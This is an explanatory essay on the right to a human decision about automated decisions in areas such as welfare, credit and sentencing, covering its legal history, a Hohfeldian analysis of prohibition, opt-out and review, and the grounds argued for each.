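# The right to a human decision: the duties it places on institutions that use automated decision systems

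## What the right is, and how one right gives rise to several duties

The right to a human decision is a person's claim to have a human make certain important decisions about them, or at least be available to remake those decisions. People hold it against institutions, meaning the public bodies and companies that use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or a university place. French law has contained a version of the right since 1978 and European Union law since 1995, and philosophers began discussing it later.

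In the white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024), a historian of Greek political thought and a philosopher of law, apply the right to decisions that bear significantly on someone's rights, duties or basic interests. Their examples are hiring, criminal sentencing, loans, welfare eligibility, university admission and priority for medical treatment. They hold that AI systems should not make some of these decisions at all. When AI may make the decision, the people subject to it should have the power either to opt out in favour of a human or to appeal to a human afterwards. For those decisions, an institution that offered an appeal but no way of opting out would, in their view, still respect the right.

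They add that ignoring these requirements is more than wrong "in some general sense", because each human being has a moral right that institutions meet the requirements in his or her own case. They leave it to democratic publics, with expert help, to work out which decisions fall where. They expect legitimate differences between cultures and do not rule out AI judges for some cases.

The right can take three forms, and each places a different duty on the institution. Under a prohibition, the institution must not let a machine make a given kind of decision, whether or not the person affected objects. Under an opt-out, the person can choose a human decision-maker before the decision is made, and the institution must then supply one. Under human review, the institution must have a human reconsider an automated decision that the person contests. Shany, in *From digital rights to international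 human rights*, surveys provisions from Europe, China, several American states and the African Union, and finds that they differ in whether the right takes the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that appraised human conduct on automatic processing that profiled the person. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that a second clause extended the rule to administrative decisions; Shany describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on relying solely on such processing. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 then required member states to create a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated aspects of a person. Italy banned such decisions outright in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object when private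 bodies made them. Hardly anyone used these rules, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) repeats the verdict that the directive's provision was a "dead letter". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept the idea in Article 22, which gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on contract or consent must still provide safeguards. At a minimum, as quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view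 and contest the decision. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), it is still disputed whether the article prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them.

These texts apply only to "solely" automated decisions, meaning those an institution reaches without meaningful human involvement. A caseworker who weighs a risk score with the rest of the file before deciding is using the machine as decision support. *The European Union general data protection regulation* observes that much real-life automation is of this kind and appears to escape the rule.

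### Claims, powers and immunities

The word "right" causes part of the trouble with a phrase like "right not to be subject to". In *Hohfeld on Rights*, an extract from his book *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1919) complained that lawyers used "right" for several different relations and then drew false conclusions from the shared name. He separated these relations and paired each with a correlative, which describes the same relation from the other person's side. The scheme is widely accepted today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which compares familiar rights such as free expression to molecules, with these relations as their elements.

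A right in the strict sense is a claim against someone who owes a corresponding duty. If you own a garden, you have a claim that your neighbour stay out of it, and your neighbour owes you a duty to stay out. A privilege is weaker because it is only the absence of a duty. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell someone to eat it if he can, but they don't agree not to interfere. He does no wrong by eating it, but they may still hold on to the dish.

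A power is the ability to change, by one's own choice, what others must do. Its correlative is a liability, which here means being exposed to such a change, not being at fault or in debt. Under the old law of inns, for example, an innkeeper whose house was open to the public did not owe a room to any particular traveller until that traveller applied properly and offered the price. The traveller created the duty by applying, and an innkeeper who then turned the traveller away breached it.

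The last pair is immunity and disability. Your neighbour cannot sell your house, whatever papers he signs, because he lacks the power to do so. That lack of power is a disability, and you have the matching immunity. A disability stops an act from taking effect, whereas a duty only makes it wrong. If you promised your neighbour never to sell to a developer and then did, you would have broken your promise, but the developer would still own the house.

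### Three arrangements in one office

An invented benefits office makes the differences easier to see. It decides 100,000 claims a year with an automated system. The system refuses 30,000 of them, 27,000 rightly and 3,000 wrongly. Human caseworkers, had they decided all 100,000, would have wrongly refused 4,000 people, and each claim would have taken them an hour. So the system wrongly refuses 3 claimants in every 100 and the caseworkers would refuse 4. Of the people holding a refusal from the system, one in ten should have had the money. (The figures leave out payments to people who were not entitled to them, which a real office would also count.)

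Under a prohibition, the office owes every claimant a standing duty not to let the system decide, whether or not the claimant asks for a human decision. A claimant who has never heard of the rule, or who would have been content with an automated decision, has the same claim as one who objects. In Hohfeld's terms, the prohibition removes the office's privilege of letting the system decide.

Lawmakers can also put the office under a disability, so that a refusal by the system has no legal effect. Suppose the system stops someone's payments. If the office merely broke a duty, the decision stands until somebody sets it aside, but if the office had no power to stop payments by machine, the money is still due. A law that only forbids automated decisions leaves open which of these applies, so its drafters should specify which.

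An opt-out works like the inn. Before any claimant asks for a human, the office is under a liability and may lawfully run all 100,000 claims through the system. A claimant who asks in time creates two duties. The office must assign a person to the case, and it must not let the system decide it.

Human review has the same structure but comes after the decision. When the claimant contests a refusal, the office acquires a duty to reconsider it. Fulfilling that duty requires a second power, the reviewer's power to change the decision. A caseworker who can explain the refusal but cannot replace it with an award has no power over the claimant's legal position, so the office has not really reconsidered anything. Unlike an opt-out, review also has the drawback that the machine's refusal is normally in force while the claimant waits.

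| | Prohibition | Opt-out | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant starts with | A claim, perhaps also an immunity | A power | A power |
| What the office starts with | A duty, perhaps also a disability | A liability | A liability |
| What creates the duty to provide a human in a given case | The rule itself | A request before the decision | A challenge after the decision |
| If the claimant stays silent | A human must still decide | The system may decide | The system's decision stands |

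The practical differences between the arrangements appear in the bottom row, because most people are silent most of the time. Huq argues that the boundary between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks once one examines how people design and use these systems, and that a right to a human decision is better understood as concerning when a human gets involved than whether one does. This fits the table's opt-outs and reviews, which differ in little except timing. A prohibition also differs in that it does not depend on the claimant doing anything.

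The UK's version of the GDPR used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes such decisions lawful by default, including most consumer credit predictions and predictions of reoffending. The institution must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition still applies to decisions based entirely or partly on special categories of personal data, such as health records. For most such decisions, people in Britain now have a power to challenge the result instead of a claim not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Both can be called a right to a human decision, so the name alone does not identify which one a person has.

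### Why these can be duties under one right

The case for grouping the three arrangements under one right, even though three separate rights would be tidier, rests on a view of what a right is. Raz (1988) argues in *The Nature of Rights* that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough, other things being equal, to hold somebody else to a duty. That interest justifies the right, which in turn justifies the duty, so we can know the right without knowing in advance every duty that will follow from it.

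Raz develops this point by criticizing an older definition by the philosopher Richard Brandt, on which a right to something means that someone has an obligation to secure it for you if you want it. He finds three mistakes in this definition, all of which bear on the benefits office. First, Brandt assumes that each right grounds a single duty, when it may ground many. Second, he assumes that the duty is to guarantee the thing itself. A right to personal security obliges people not to assault or imprison you, but it doesn't oblige anyone to protect you from every accident. Third, he makes the duty depend on the right-holder's wishes, whereas the right to education grounds a duty to provide educational opportunities whether or not the individual wants them. If Brandt were correct on this third point, a right to a human decision could produce only duties that depend on the claimant's wishes,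 such as opt-outs and reviews, and a prohibition would need some other explanation.

Some duties apply only once someone chooses to activate them. An employee's duty to follow instructions, for example, requires nothing until the employer gives one. According to Raz, when a duty is conditional because the right-holder has an interest in someone being able to activate it at will, the right confers a power on that person. The office can therefore decide whether its duty should be conditional by identifying the interest at stake. If claimants' interest is in having a say over who decides, an opt-out serves them and a prohibition may even get in their way. If they have the interest regardless of what they choose, as with schooling, a conditional duty protects it badly, because those who never ask get nothing.

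Powers also need to be protected by ordinary duties. Raz argues that the interest that gives people the power to bind themselves by promising also grounds a duty on everyone else not to prevent them from doing so, for instance by denying them the means to communicate a promise. An office that made its opt-out form hard to find, or removed it in busy months, would be interfering with people's power to opt out in much the same way.

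A right can also give rise to new duties as circumstances change. Raz notes that the right to political participation is old, but that it justifies a duty on government to publish its plans before deciding and its reasons afterwards only in modern states with enormous bureaucracies. He adds that English law imposed no such duty when he wrote. The right gave lawmakers a reason to create a legal duty, and until they did, the duty was only moral. A right to a human decision could have a similar history. While clerks decided every claim, nobody had reason to demand a human decision, and an interest in having one could have gone unnoticed until there was an alternative.

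It is less clear whether the right itself is new. Ober and Tasioulas call it novel. Shany finds it hard to tie to privacy, freedom of expression or due process, and concludes that adding it to human rights law would mean creating a new right. On Raz's account, the duties could be new even though the interest behind them is old, so much of this disagreement is about what counts as a new right.

A more serious doubt about the right's unity comes from Raz's warning that a general right may be only a generalisation. If one set of considerations justifies free political speech, another free commercial speech and another free artistic expression, and nothing justifies all of them together, then "freedom of expression" is just a name for several independent rights. Similarly, a defendant awaiting sentence and a claimant refused a benefit may need a human decision for unrelated reasons. Whether the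 right to a human decision is a single right therefore depends on its ground, the interest or value that justifies it, and cannot be settled by examining the three duties alone. Candidates for the ground include accuracy, participation and dignity.

A right gives rise to further duties when it needs protecting against failure. Waldron, in *Rights and Human Rights*, adopts Raz's definition and applies it to the right not to be tortured. Anyone in a position to torture has a duty not to. Other people have duties to investigate allegations and bring those responsible to justice, and others have duties to train the police so that torture becomes less likely. He has called these "waves of duties". For the benefits office, a prohibition or an opt-out would be an early wave. Later waves, which may fall on different people, would include duties to train caseworkers to disagree with the system, record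 who decided each claim, and investigate when a claimant says that no human looked at it. Waldron observes that one can know a right exists before knowing who must do what about it, and that accepting the right is then a reason to find out.

The view that one right gives rise to several duties has plenty of support. Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, calls it the Multiple Duty View and finds it in the work of Henry Shue, John Tasioulas and Rowan Cruft. Phillips also notes that human rights bodies routinely say each right brings duties to "respect, protect, and fulfil".

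One objection to basing a right on an interest is that interests compete, so enough opposing interests could seemingly outweigh the right, and it would lose the firmness that made it worth claiming. Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, replies that this confuses a right with the interest behind it. The content of a right is the content of its duties, and a duty excludes some opposing reasons instead of being weighed against them one by one. Basing rights on interests also doesn't commit anyone to maximising the total fulfilment of interests. The reply is a good one, but it protects only duties that already exist. An interest must first be strong enough to create a duty, and the burdens that duty would impose count in deciding whether it is.

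### What feasibility and burden rule out

According to Tasioulas, everyone in a given historical setting has a human right to something when three conditions are met. Having it must serve a basic interest of every human being in that setting. That interest must be important enough, in each person's case, to justify imposing duties on others. And those duties must be feasible, given human nature and the social life of the time.

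The argument can fail in several places. Some duties are impossible because an institution could not fulfil them for everybody together. There is no right to live in luxury, for example, because there is not enough to go round, even if any one person could have a palace. Other duties would destroy the value of what they were meant to deliver. Being loved is about as important as anything in life, Tasioulas remarks, but nobody can have a right to romantic love, since its value depends on the lover giving it freely. A similar limit probably applies to the benefits office, which can owe a claimant a human who reads the file and can change the result, but probably not the caseworker's heartfelt sympathy.

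A duty that is possible and well supported may still place too heavy a burden on the people who bear it, or use up what they need to fulfil other rights. In Tasioulas's example, a right to the highest attainable standard of health care for everyone probably fails for this reason, while a right to some less demanding level of care survives.

At the office, a full prohibition would require 100,000 caseworker hours a year. This is possible, since people did this kind of work before automated systems existed. Whether it is too much depends on what else caseworkers would have done with those hours. An opt-out or a review takes up caseworkers' time only when claimants use it, so either may be acceptable even if a full prohibition is too burdensome. Courts face the problem on a far larger scale. Ober and Tasioulas mention backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil when setting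 out the case for AI judges, which they then criticise. If requiring a human judge made people wait many more years for a judgment, it would also burden the right of access to justice.

An institution cannot simply plead expense, though. Tasioulas denies that adding up burdens and benefits across people can establish which rights exist. Compulsory transplants might save more lives than they take, but the sick still have no right to other people's organs. At this stage, he also gives no weight to burdens that arise from the duty-bearer's own moral mistakes, so an employer's dislike of hiring gay teachers does not count against the teachers' right. By the same reasoning, an office could count its caseworkers' hours as a burden, but not its managers' view that benefit claimants are unworthy of anyone's time.

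Technology can strengthen or weaken the case for a right or duty. On Tasioulas's account, there may now be a right to help with reproduction that did not exist before IVF, and some present rights may lapse for future generations if population growth or climate change makes them too burdensome to fulfil. A system that handled routine claims well could free enough staff time that the office would owe people human review it previously lacked the capacity to provide. The same system could leave the office with so few trained caseworkers that a prohibition became much harder to comply with.

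### Duties owed to someone, and other good reasons

A public body can have excellent reasons, unrelated to any claimant's rights, for keeping human decision-makers. It may want to preserve decent jobs or public confidence. Ober and Tasioulas worry that judges who stop deciding cases will lose the skill, and that society will then lack the competence to hold the machines and their makers to account. These reasons may well be enough to justify a policy, but an office that ignored them would not, by doing so, wrong the person whose claim it was processing.

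According to Tasioulas, a duty is owed to a person when the positive case for it rests on that person's interests alone. He contrasts this with mercy. A judge may have a duty to be merciful in sentencing, but a properly convicted offender normally has no right to a sentence below what he deserves. His own interest in leniency is not enough to create that right, so the argument for mercy has to include the common good. But his interest in not receiving more than he deserves plausibly does ground a right.

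Automation spares the office's claimants 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, which is a strong general reason to use it. But Waldron describes rights as forcing us to attend to what one individual's interest requires, even where protecting it does not advance the greater interests of all. On that account, the reduction in errors does not by itself defeat a claimant's argument that the office owed her a human decision. It does mean that she needs to say which interest a human decision would protect, because if it is only her interest in a correct answer, the machine is more likely to give her one.

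The person wronged also has special standing to resent the breach and to forgive it, and sometimes, Tasioulas adds, a power to waive the duty, releasing the other party from it. Waldron notes that the law may allow only the person whose interest grounds the duty to sue to enforce it. Article 22's exception for explicit consent works much like a waiver. Such an exception makes sense if the duty exists for the sake of the person consenting, but much less sense if a legislature forbids automated sentencing partly to keep judges competent. A defendant who agrees to automated sentencing can give up his own claim, but he has no authority to set aside the legislature's other reason.

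## Why a human decision might be owed, and which duty each reason supports

A claimant who wants a person to decide her benefit claim has to say what a person would give her that a machine could not. Her answer is the ground of her right, and it determines which of the three duties the office owes her. Several common answers depend on machines being bad at the job, so they may fail as machines improve. The test for each ground is therefore whether the claimant would still have a complaint if the office bought a system that decided more accurately than its caseworkers and explained its decisions better than they do.

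### Accuracy

The simplest argument is that an office should have people decide because they make fewer wrongful refusals than machines, and a wrongful refusal harms the claimant's interest in getting what the law entitles her to. But the claim that people make fewer wrongful refusals is often false. On the evidence available in 2020, Huq concluded that where either could do the task, machine-learning tools often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than officials do. In one study he cites, on arraignments for domestic violence, Richard Berk and colleagues estimated that letting a forecasting tool decide whom to release could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%.

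Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, given how well automation performs in fields such as health care and transport. This would be puzzling if accuracy were the only reason to require a human, because the more harm an error does, the stronger the reason to use whichever decision-maker makes fewer errors.

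In a better version of the argument, accuracy supports human review of individual cases even if the machine does better overall. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. A human who examined contested refusals could correct mistakes like this and leave the machine to decide everything else.

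Huq answers that people whom the system rightly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal as well as the Catherine Taylors, and that some of the Elizabeth Taylors will win. Whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merit of their case. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding a risk score.

Whether review reduces errors depends on who appeals and how well reviewers distinguish wrong refusals from right ones. Suppose W wrongly refused claimants and R rightly refused claimants appeal. If reviewers correctly overturn a share c of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn a share m of the right ones, review removes cW errors and adds mR. It reduces the total only if cW is greater than mR.

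The invented benefits office had 3,000 wrongful refusals and 27,000 rightful ones. Suppose its reviewers overturn 60% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the rightful ones. If they reviewed all 30,000, they would correct 1,800 errors and make 2,700 new ones. If they reviewed only appeals, and half of the wrongly refused and a tenth of the rightly refused appealed, they would correct 900 errors and make 270. Review looks better in both cases if a wrongful refusal counts as worse than a wrongful payment, as it would for many people. Huq is right that an office shouldn't assume that wrongly refused people are this much more likely to appeal. It shouldn't rule this out either without evidence, which it can get by checking a sample of its appeals.

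Huq adds that reviewing cases one at a time may be a poor use of money. If the system refused Taylor because of a bad database, correcting the whole database instead of just her file would help everyone in it. Errors may also fall more heavily on one race or sex. Huq regards this as a serious but separate wrong, since human officials' errors also fall unequally.

Accuracy supports whichever arrangement produces the fewest errors. That could be human review, or a ban on automated decisions where the machine does worse than people. If the machine does better and reviewers don't reduce its errors, accuracy gives the claimant no reason to ask for a human decision and the office some reason to refuse one.

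### Being heard

Catherine Taylor knew something that her background check missed, which suggests that a claimant needs a chance to give her information to someone who can act on it. Huq replies that the law often fixes a closed list of relevant facts, in which case new considerations make no difference. If the only question is whether you drove above 50 miles an hour, your reasons for hurrying are irrelevant. But Taylor needed someone to correct false information in the check, not to consider a new kind of fact. Even the most rigid rule gives a wrong result when someone applies it to a false record, and Huq himself notes that agencies may have financial reasons to leave their records in a poor state.

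The argument's weak step is assuming that only a person can take in the correction. A system that accepted Taylor's statement, checked it and decided again would have given her what she needed, so the need to take in new information doesn't by itself require a person.

Other writers hold that being heard matters even when it changes nothing. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law whom Huq quotes, thinks that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity denies their self-worth. Huq has several doubts. The American right to counsel mostly protects a defendant's choice of a lawyer to speak for them, though it looks like a right to take part in one's own trial. Appearing before a human official can also be degrading, since an overworked stranger ranks people in a few minutes, airs their failings and may dislike them. Huq suspects that the wish for a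 human listener is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and one that the next generation may not share.

The description of bad hearings is convincing, and it gives some claimants an excellent reason not to want one. This supports letting claimants choose, but it doesn't weaken the case for giving a hearing to those who want one. Huq also admits that he has no complete reply to the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as responsible equals. Huq says only that he doesn't find the idea compelling.

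If participation is a reason for a human decision, it best supports a duty to offer an opt-out from automated decisions. Being heard matters most before the decider has made up their mind, and a claimant who would rather not face a caseworker loses nothing by not opting out. Human review is second best because the claimant has to argue against a decision already in force. Neither argument supports prohibiting automated decisions. A more accurate machine could take a claimant's statement and act on it, but whether she would have been heard depends on what kind of listener she needs, not on the machine's accuracy.

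### The reasons that actually produced the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appellate judges. He addresses his opponents' strongest argument, which is that software is consistent and human judges often aren't. He reports a study, cited by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which American judges received asylum applications at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. If the rule of law means treating like cases alike, machines look like an improvement.

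He argues that law guides people by giving them rules to consider when they decide what to do, and that this works only if officials later judge them by the same rules. On his account, people can check whether officials did so, and challenge them if they didn't, only when officials give reasons, and those reasons help only if they are the ones that produced the decision.

The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that an AI judge is good enough if its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, however it arrived at them. Tasioulas thinks this confuses a decision that matches the law with one reached by following it. He describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by relying on snow in the background. Another program, Lex Machina, reportedly predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent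 lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If a court let it decide cases, many results might be correct, and a second program could write a persuasive opinion for each. But the litigant would get a rationalisation, which Tasioulas calls a "fool's gold version" of a justification.

One reply is that people rationalise too. Huq argues that human minds may be about as opaque as machine-learning tools, and that the state often gives no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that an automated decision has reasons behind it, because designers chose the system's data and target with purposes in mind.

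None of this would satisfy a claimant whose income the office has just stopped. The designers' purposes may explain why the system looks at earnings records, but not why it refused *her*. Tasioulas answers the point about human rationalising by saying that human judges can at least decide for the reasons they give, and that we can reasonably hope they will. This reply is also weak, because it doesn't help a claimant whose caseworker invented the reason.

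His complaint does not apply if the legal grounds a system states are the ones that actually drove its decision, and he allows that older programs built from explicit rules might meet this condition. The better machine could therefore answer his complaint completely. His argument supports a claim to true reasons, and a human is one way of supplying them.

If the machine cannot give reasons for its decision, the office should provide human review in which the reviewer decides the case afresh. A reviewer who looks at the machine's refusal and then writes a justification for it is doing what Tasioulas objects to. If nobody can explain why a system decides as it does, there is a case for prohibiting that system from deciding, but not for prohibiting machines in general.

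### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas thinks that current AI systems cannot take responsibility for a decision, even if their explanations are true and clear. A human judge commits to the law, to deciding according to it, and to the particular decision as what the law requires. Because the judge can weigh and make these commitments, the judge can take responsibility for the decision, and the litigant can hold the judge responsible. Current AI systems make no commitments, so they cannot answer for a decision in this sense.

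As evidence that people value this, he gives the example of a litigant who loses and thinks the judge was wrong, but still cares that a judge considered the law and stood behind the ruling. He also mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Volokh treats a judge's sense of responsibility as a means to sound results. On that view, there is nothing to regret if machines get sounder results without it.

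Defenders of automation can say that someone is always responsible for an automated decision, because people chose the system, its data and its use. Tasioulas calls this a "vitally important point" but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The director of the benefits office can justify the system to all 100,000 claimants by showing that it errs less often than caseworkers, but if one claimant asks who decided to refuse her, the director can't name anyone. The distinction seems right, and making the system more accurate wouldn't remove it. Only a machine that could make commitments would, so this reason for a human decision depends on what kind of thing decides and hardly at all on how well it performs.

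Human review usually satisfies the demand for answerability, because an official who takes over a contested refusal, considers it and either adopts or replaces it gives the claimant someone who answers for the decision. An opt-out satisfies the demand earlier. Prohibiting automated decisions would need a further reason, such as harm so final that having someone answer for it later is no use. Judges also answer to the community in whose name they act, so a defendant who waives his interest in answerability waives only his own part of it. Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for answerability.

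### Reciprocity between people who share a human condition

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor works by trial and error, prescribes without explaining and hurries on to the next patient. The free doctor discusses the illness with the patient, learns from him and persuades him before treating him. Tasioulas takes the free doctor's relationship with his patient as a model for law. Citizens guide their conduct by the same rules officials use to judge them, and each side treats the other as someone who can reason about what the rules require. He calls this "reciprocity or community". This relationship holds between human beings generally and between members of a political community, and a jury extends it by letting ordinary citizens judge.

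One can see this happening in a trial, where the parties make their case and the judge's reasons respond to it. It is much harder to see in a benefits office, where the caseworker has an hour for the file and never meets the claimant. Tasioulas accepts that the value can shrink or disappear, for instance when decisions regularly depart from the law or the law is grossly unjust. He again relies on the possibility that human institutions could live up to the ideal. That is a good reason to preserve trials, where they sometimes do, but a weaker reason to keep human decisions in high-volume paperwork, which institutions most want to automate.

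Of the reasons for a human decision, solidarity between people contrasts most sharply with accuracy. A sufficiently accurate machine would remove the complaint about accuracy, but the complaint about solidarity would remain, because even a machine that was always right would not be a fellow member of any group.

An opt-out protects the claimant's own interest in such a relationship, because a relationship that the office forces on her is unlikely to be worth much. In trials, fellow citizens may also have a stake in judging one another under shared laws. If they do, a defendant cannot give up their stake by agreeing to be judged by a machine. This reason therefore gives some support to prohibiting machine judgment in trials, which would protect the practice of citizens judging one another whatever an individual defendant preferred.

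### Judgment by someone who could stand in one's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their case for human judgment on the fact that a judge can become a defendant. They call judgment role-reversible when those who judge are exposed to the same process and penalties as those they judge. Self-governing people live under judgments that they or their equals impose. In a criminal jury trial, the paper's main example, a juror who convicts someone accepts a practice that could one day convict the juror. A machine can't be sent to prison, so it would not be exposed to the penalties it imposed. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

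Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a deontic reason, meaning one that holds as a matter of duty even if machines become better in every measurable respect. They add that judges who could change places with the defendant are more willing to show mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. A legislature has reason to consider the point about mercy, but an offender usually has no right to mercy, so the point adds little to the offender's own claim to a human decision.

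Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge. He denies that it must therefore be necessary when machines judge, because role-reversibility serves other ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends without it. By analogy, town councillors should have to pay the taxes they vote for, since exempt councillors might tax everybody else too heavily. A machine that set the tax rate would have no tax bill of its own to avoid, so it would not need this rule.

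Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that self-rule is more than a safeguard, since a town that taxes itself differs from one taxed at the same rate by a benevolent outsider. If self-rule matters for its own sake, the case for human judges holds even when the machine is better, but if it matters as protection against callous or self-interested judges, a machine with neither fault may do as well.

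This ground also applies unevenly. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, but salaried officials are fairly unlikely ever to claim the benefits they refuse to others. Where the ground does apply, it supports a prohibition on automated verdicts. The defendant alone cannot waive that prohibition, because self-rule belongs to the whole community.

### Recognition and bearing the moral weight

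Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that automated decisions can degrade people even when every expert agrees with the result. The argument does not rely on bias, opacity or error.

1. Every person is entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons, whatever their merits.
2. When a decision reaches the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, this respect requires somebody to understand what it means for that person and to endorse it as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
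3. An AI system can pursue goals, but it does not share human vulnerability and cannot take up moral responsibility.
4. So an institution that leaves such a decision to AI fails to respect the person, whether or not the decision is correct.

Susienka focuses on people who already owe something to the person affected, such as doctors to their patients and judges to defendants. In this view, a doctor who passes on a machine's conclusion without making it their own has not done their job.

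Part of the complaint is that a machine treats people as members of a statistical group. Susienka wants a judgment about her own case, and objects to "a report about people like me". This part is less secure, because, as Huq points out, people generalise too, and designers can give a machine individual evidence. He finds a real difference only in a narrow class of cases, which he explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, relies on those odds to conclude that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and concludes the same from looking at it. The friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour in a way that the owner's doesn't. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

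This matters when the state blames someone for a past act, because punishing people on the basis of probability gives them no incentive to behave well. It matters much less for predictions, which states mostly use these tools to make. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a more moderate position than Susienka's. It connects dignity with the harm that data-driven rules can do to people who don't fit them, but adds that respecting dignity doesn't always mean deciding in their favour, and that a bare right to dignity is too abstract to apply. A machine that looked properly for exceptions could meet this demand for dignity.

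The claim about moral weight doesn't depend on statistics, and it is harder to rebut. One difficulty is that many officials show no sign of feeling that weight. A judge who hears forty cases in a morning may feel nothing about the later ones. Susienka considers this a failing in the judge, but an institution cannot owe anyone a feeling. It can have a named official learn the facts and the consequences, endorse the decision and tell the person affected. This is probably the most that the claim can require, and a better machine would not meet that requirement.

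Human review meets the demand only for those who object. Everyone else receives a decision whose weight nobody bore. An opt-out does better, and it suits Susienka's remark that people should be able to have an AI judge if that is what they want, for example because the courts of their country have a history of treating people like them unfairly. For decisions about liberty and health one could argue for a prohibition, but Susienka leaves the boundaries to public deliberation. (Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although his article argues against it.)

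Susienka also argues that officials who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, since they lose the capacity to take responsibility. Like the worry about judges losing their skill, this is a reason for a policy and not part of the claimant's right.

### Democratic values

The worry about officials extends to citizens in general. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and fears that people who leave hard decisions to machines will lose it. She also uses the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's argument that, in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may begin to doubt the law, while a machine could apply it for decades without anyone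 having to face that question.

Huq discusses similar concerns. Machine decisions cost little, so governments may use their powers more often. Large institutions hold the data and the computers, so automation may increase their power over everybody else. Human officials also apply the law with some flexibility, which lets it develop. Huq is sympathetic to these concerns but objects to a right to a human decision as the remedy. He thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect a right that individuals must exercise one by one to restrain a powerful institution, and that decades of experience with procedural rights in criminal justice give little cause for optimism. In his view, regular audits and direct measures against concentrated power would do more. The abstract of a talk listed by OxTalks reaches a similar view after considering dignity, the wish for a judge who grasps moral reasons,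 and democratic values. It suggests that the right can be justified, but that the justification is surprisingly complicated and broader principles of justice may often serve the same ends better.

This objection works well against opt-outs and human review, which protect democracy only if enough people use them. It is weaker against a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. But it is doubtful that a prohibition on this ground is owed to the claimant. Her own interest in a democratic society is tiny compared with the burden the rule imposes, so the argument from democracy succeeds only if it also counts everyone else's interest. It therefore supports a duty to the public more readily than a right of hers. Better machines don't weaken the argument and may strengthen it, because people will be more willing to let them decide.

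### Better decisions instead of human ones

Huq sorts the possible justifications into four groups, which concern accuracy across the population, the interests of the person affected, the character of the decision itself (whether it is reasoned and individual), and the effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right, though some might justify keeping a human in particular places.

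Two of Huq's choices limit what this verdict establishes. He declines to rely on dignity or autonomy without a fuller theory of what they mean, and he finds no suitable one. Tasioulas and Susienka have since tried to provide one. Huq also treats the right only as a demand for human judgment after a machine has classified someone, because he takes the right to concern when a human gets involved. His arguments therefore bear most directly on human review, and the most detailed ones concern review as a way to reduce errors. They leave open whether a person might reasonably prefer in advance, for reasons other than reducing errors, that a caseworker decide.

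Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, he means that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry performance standards. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, for a score whose predicted risks match actual outcomes. Huq adds that lawyers still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of the system. The institution would have a duty to test and repair the system, which benefits everyone, including people who would never have appealed.

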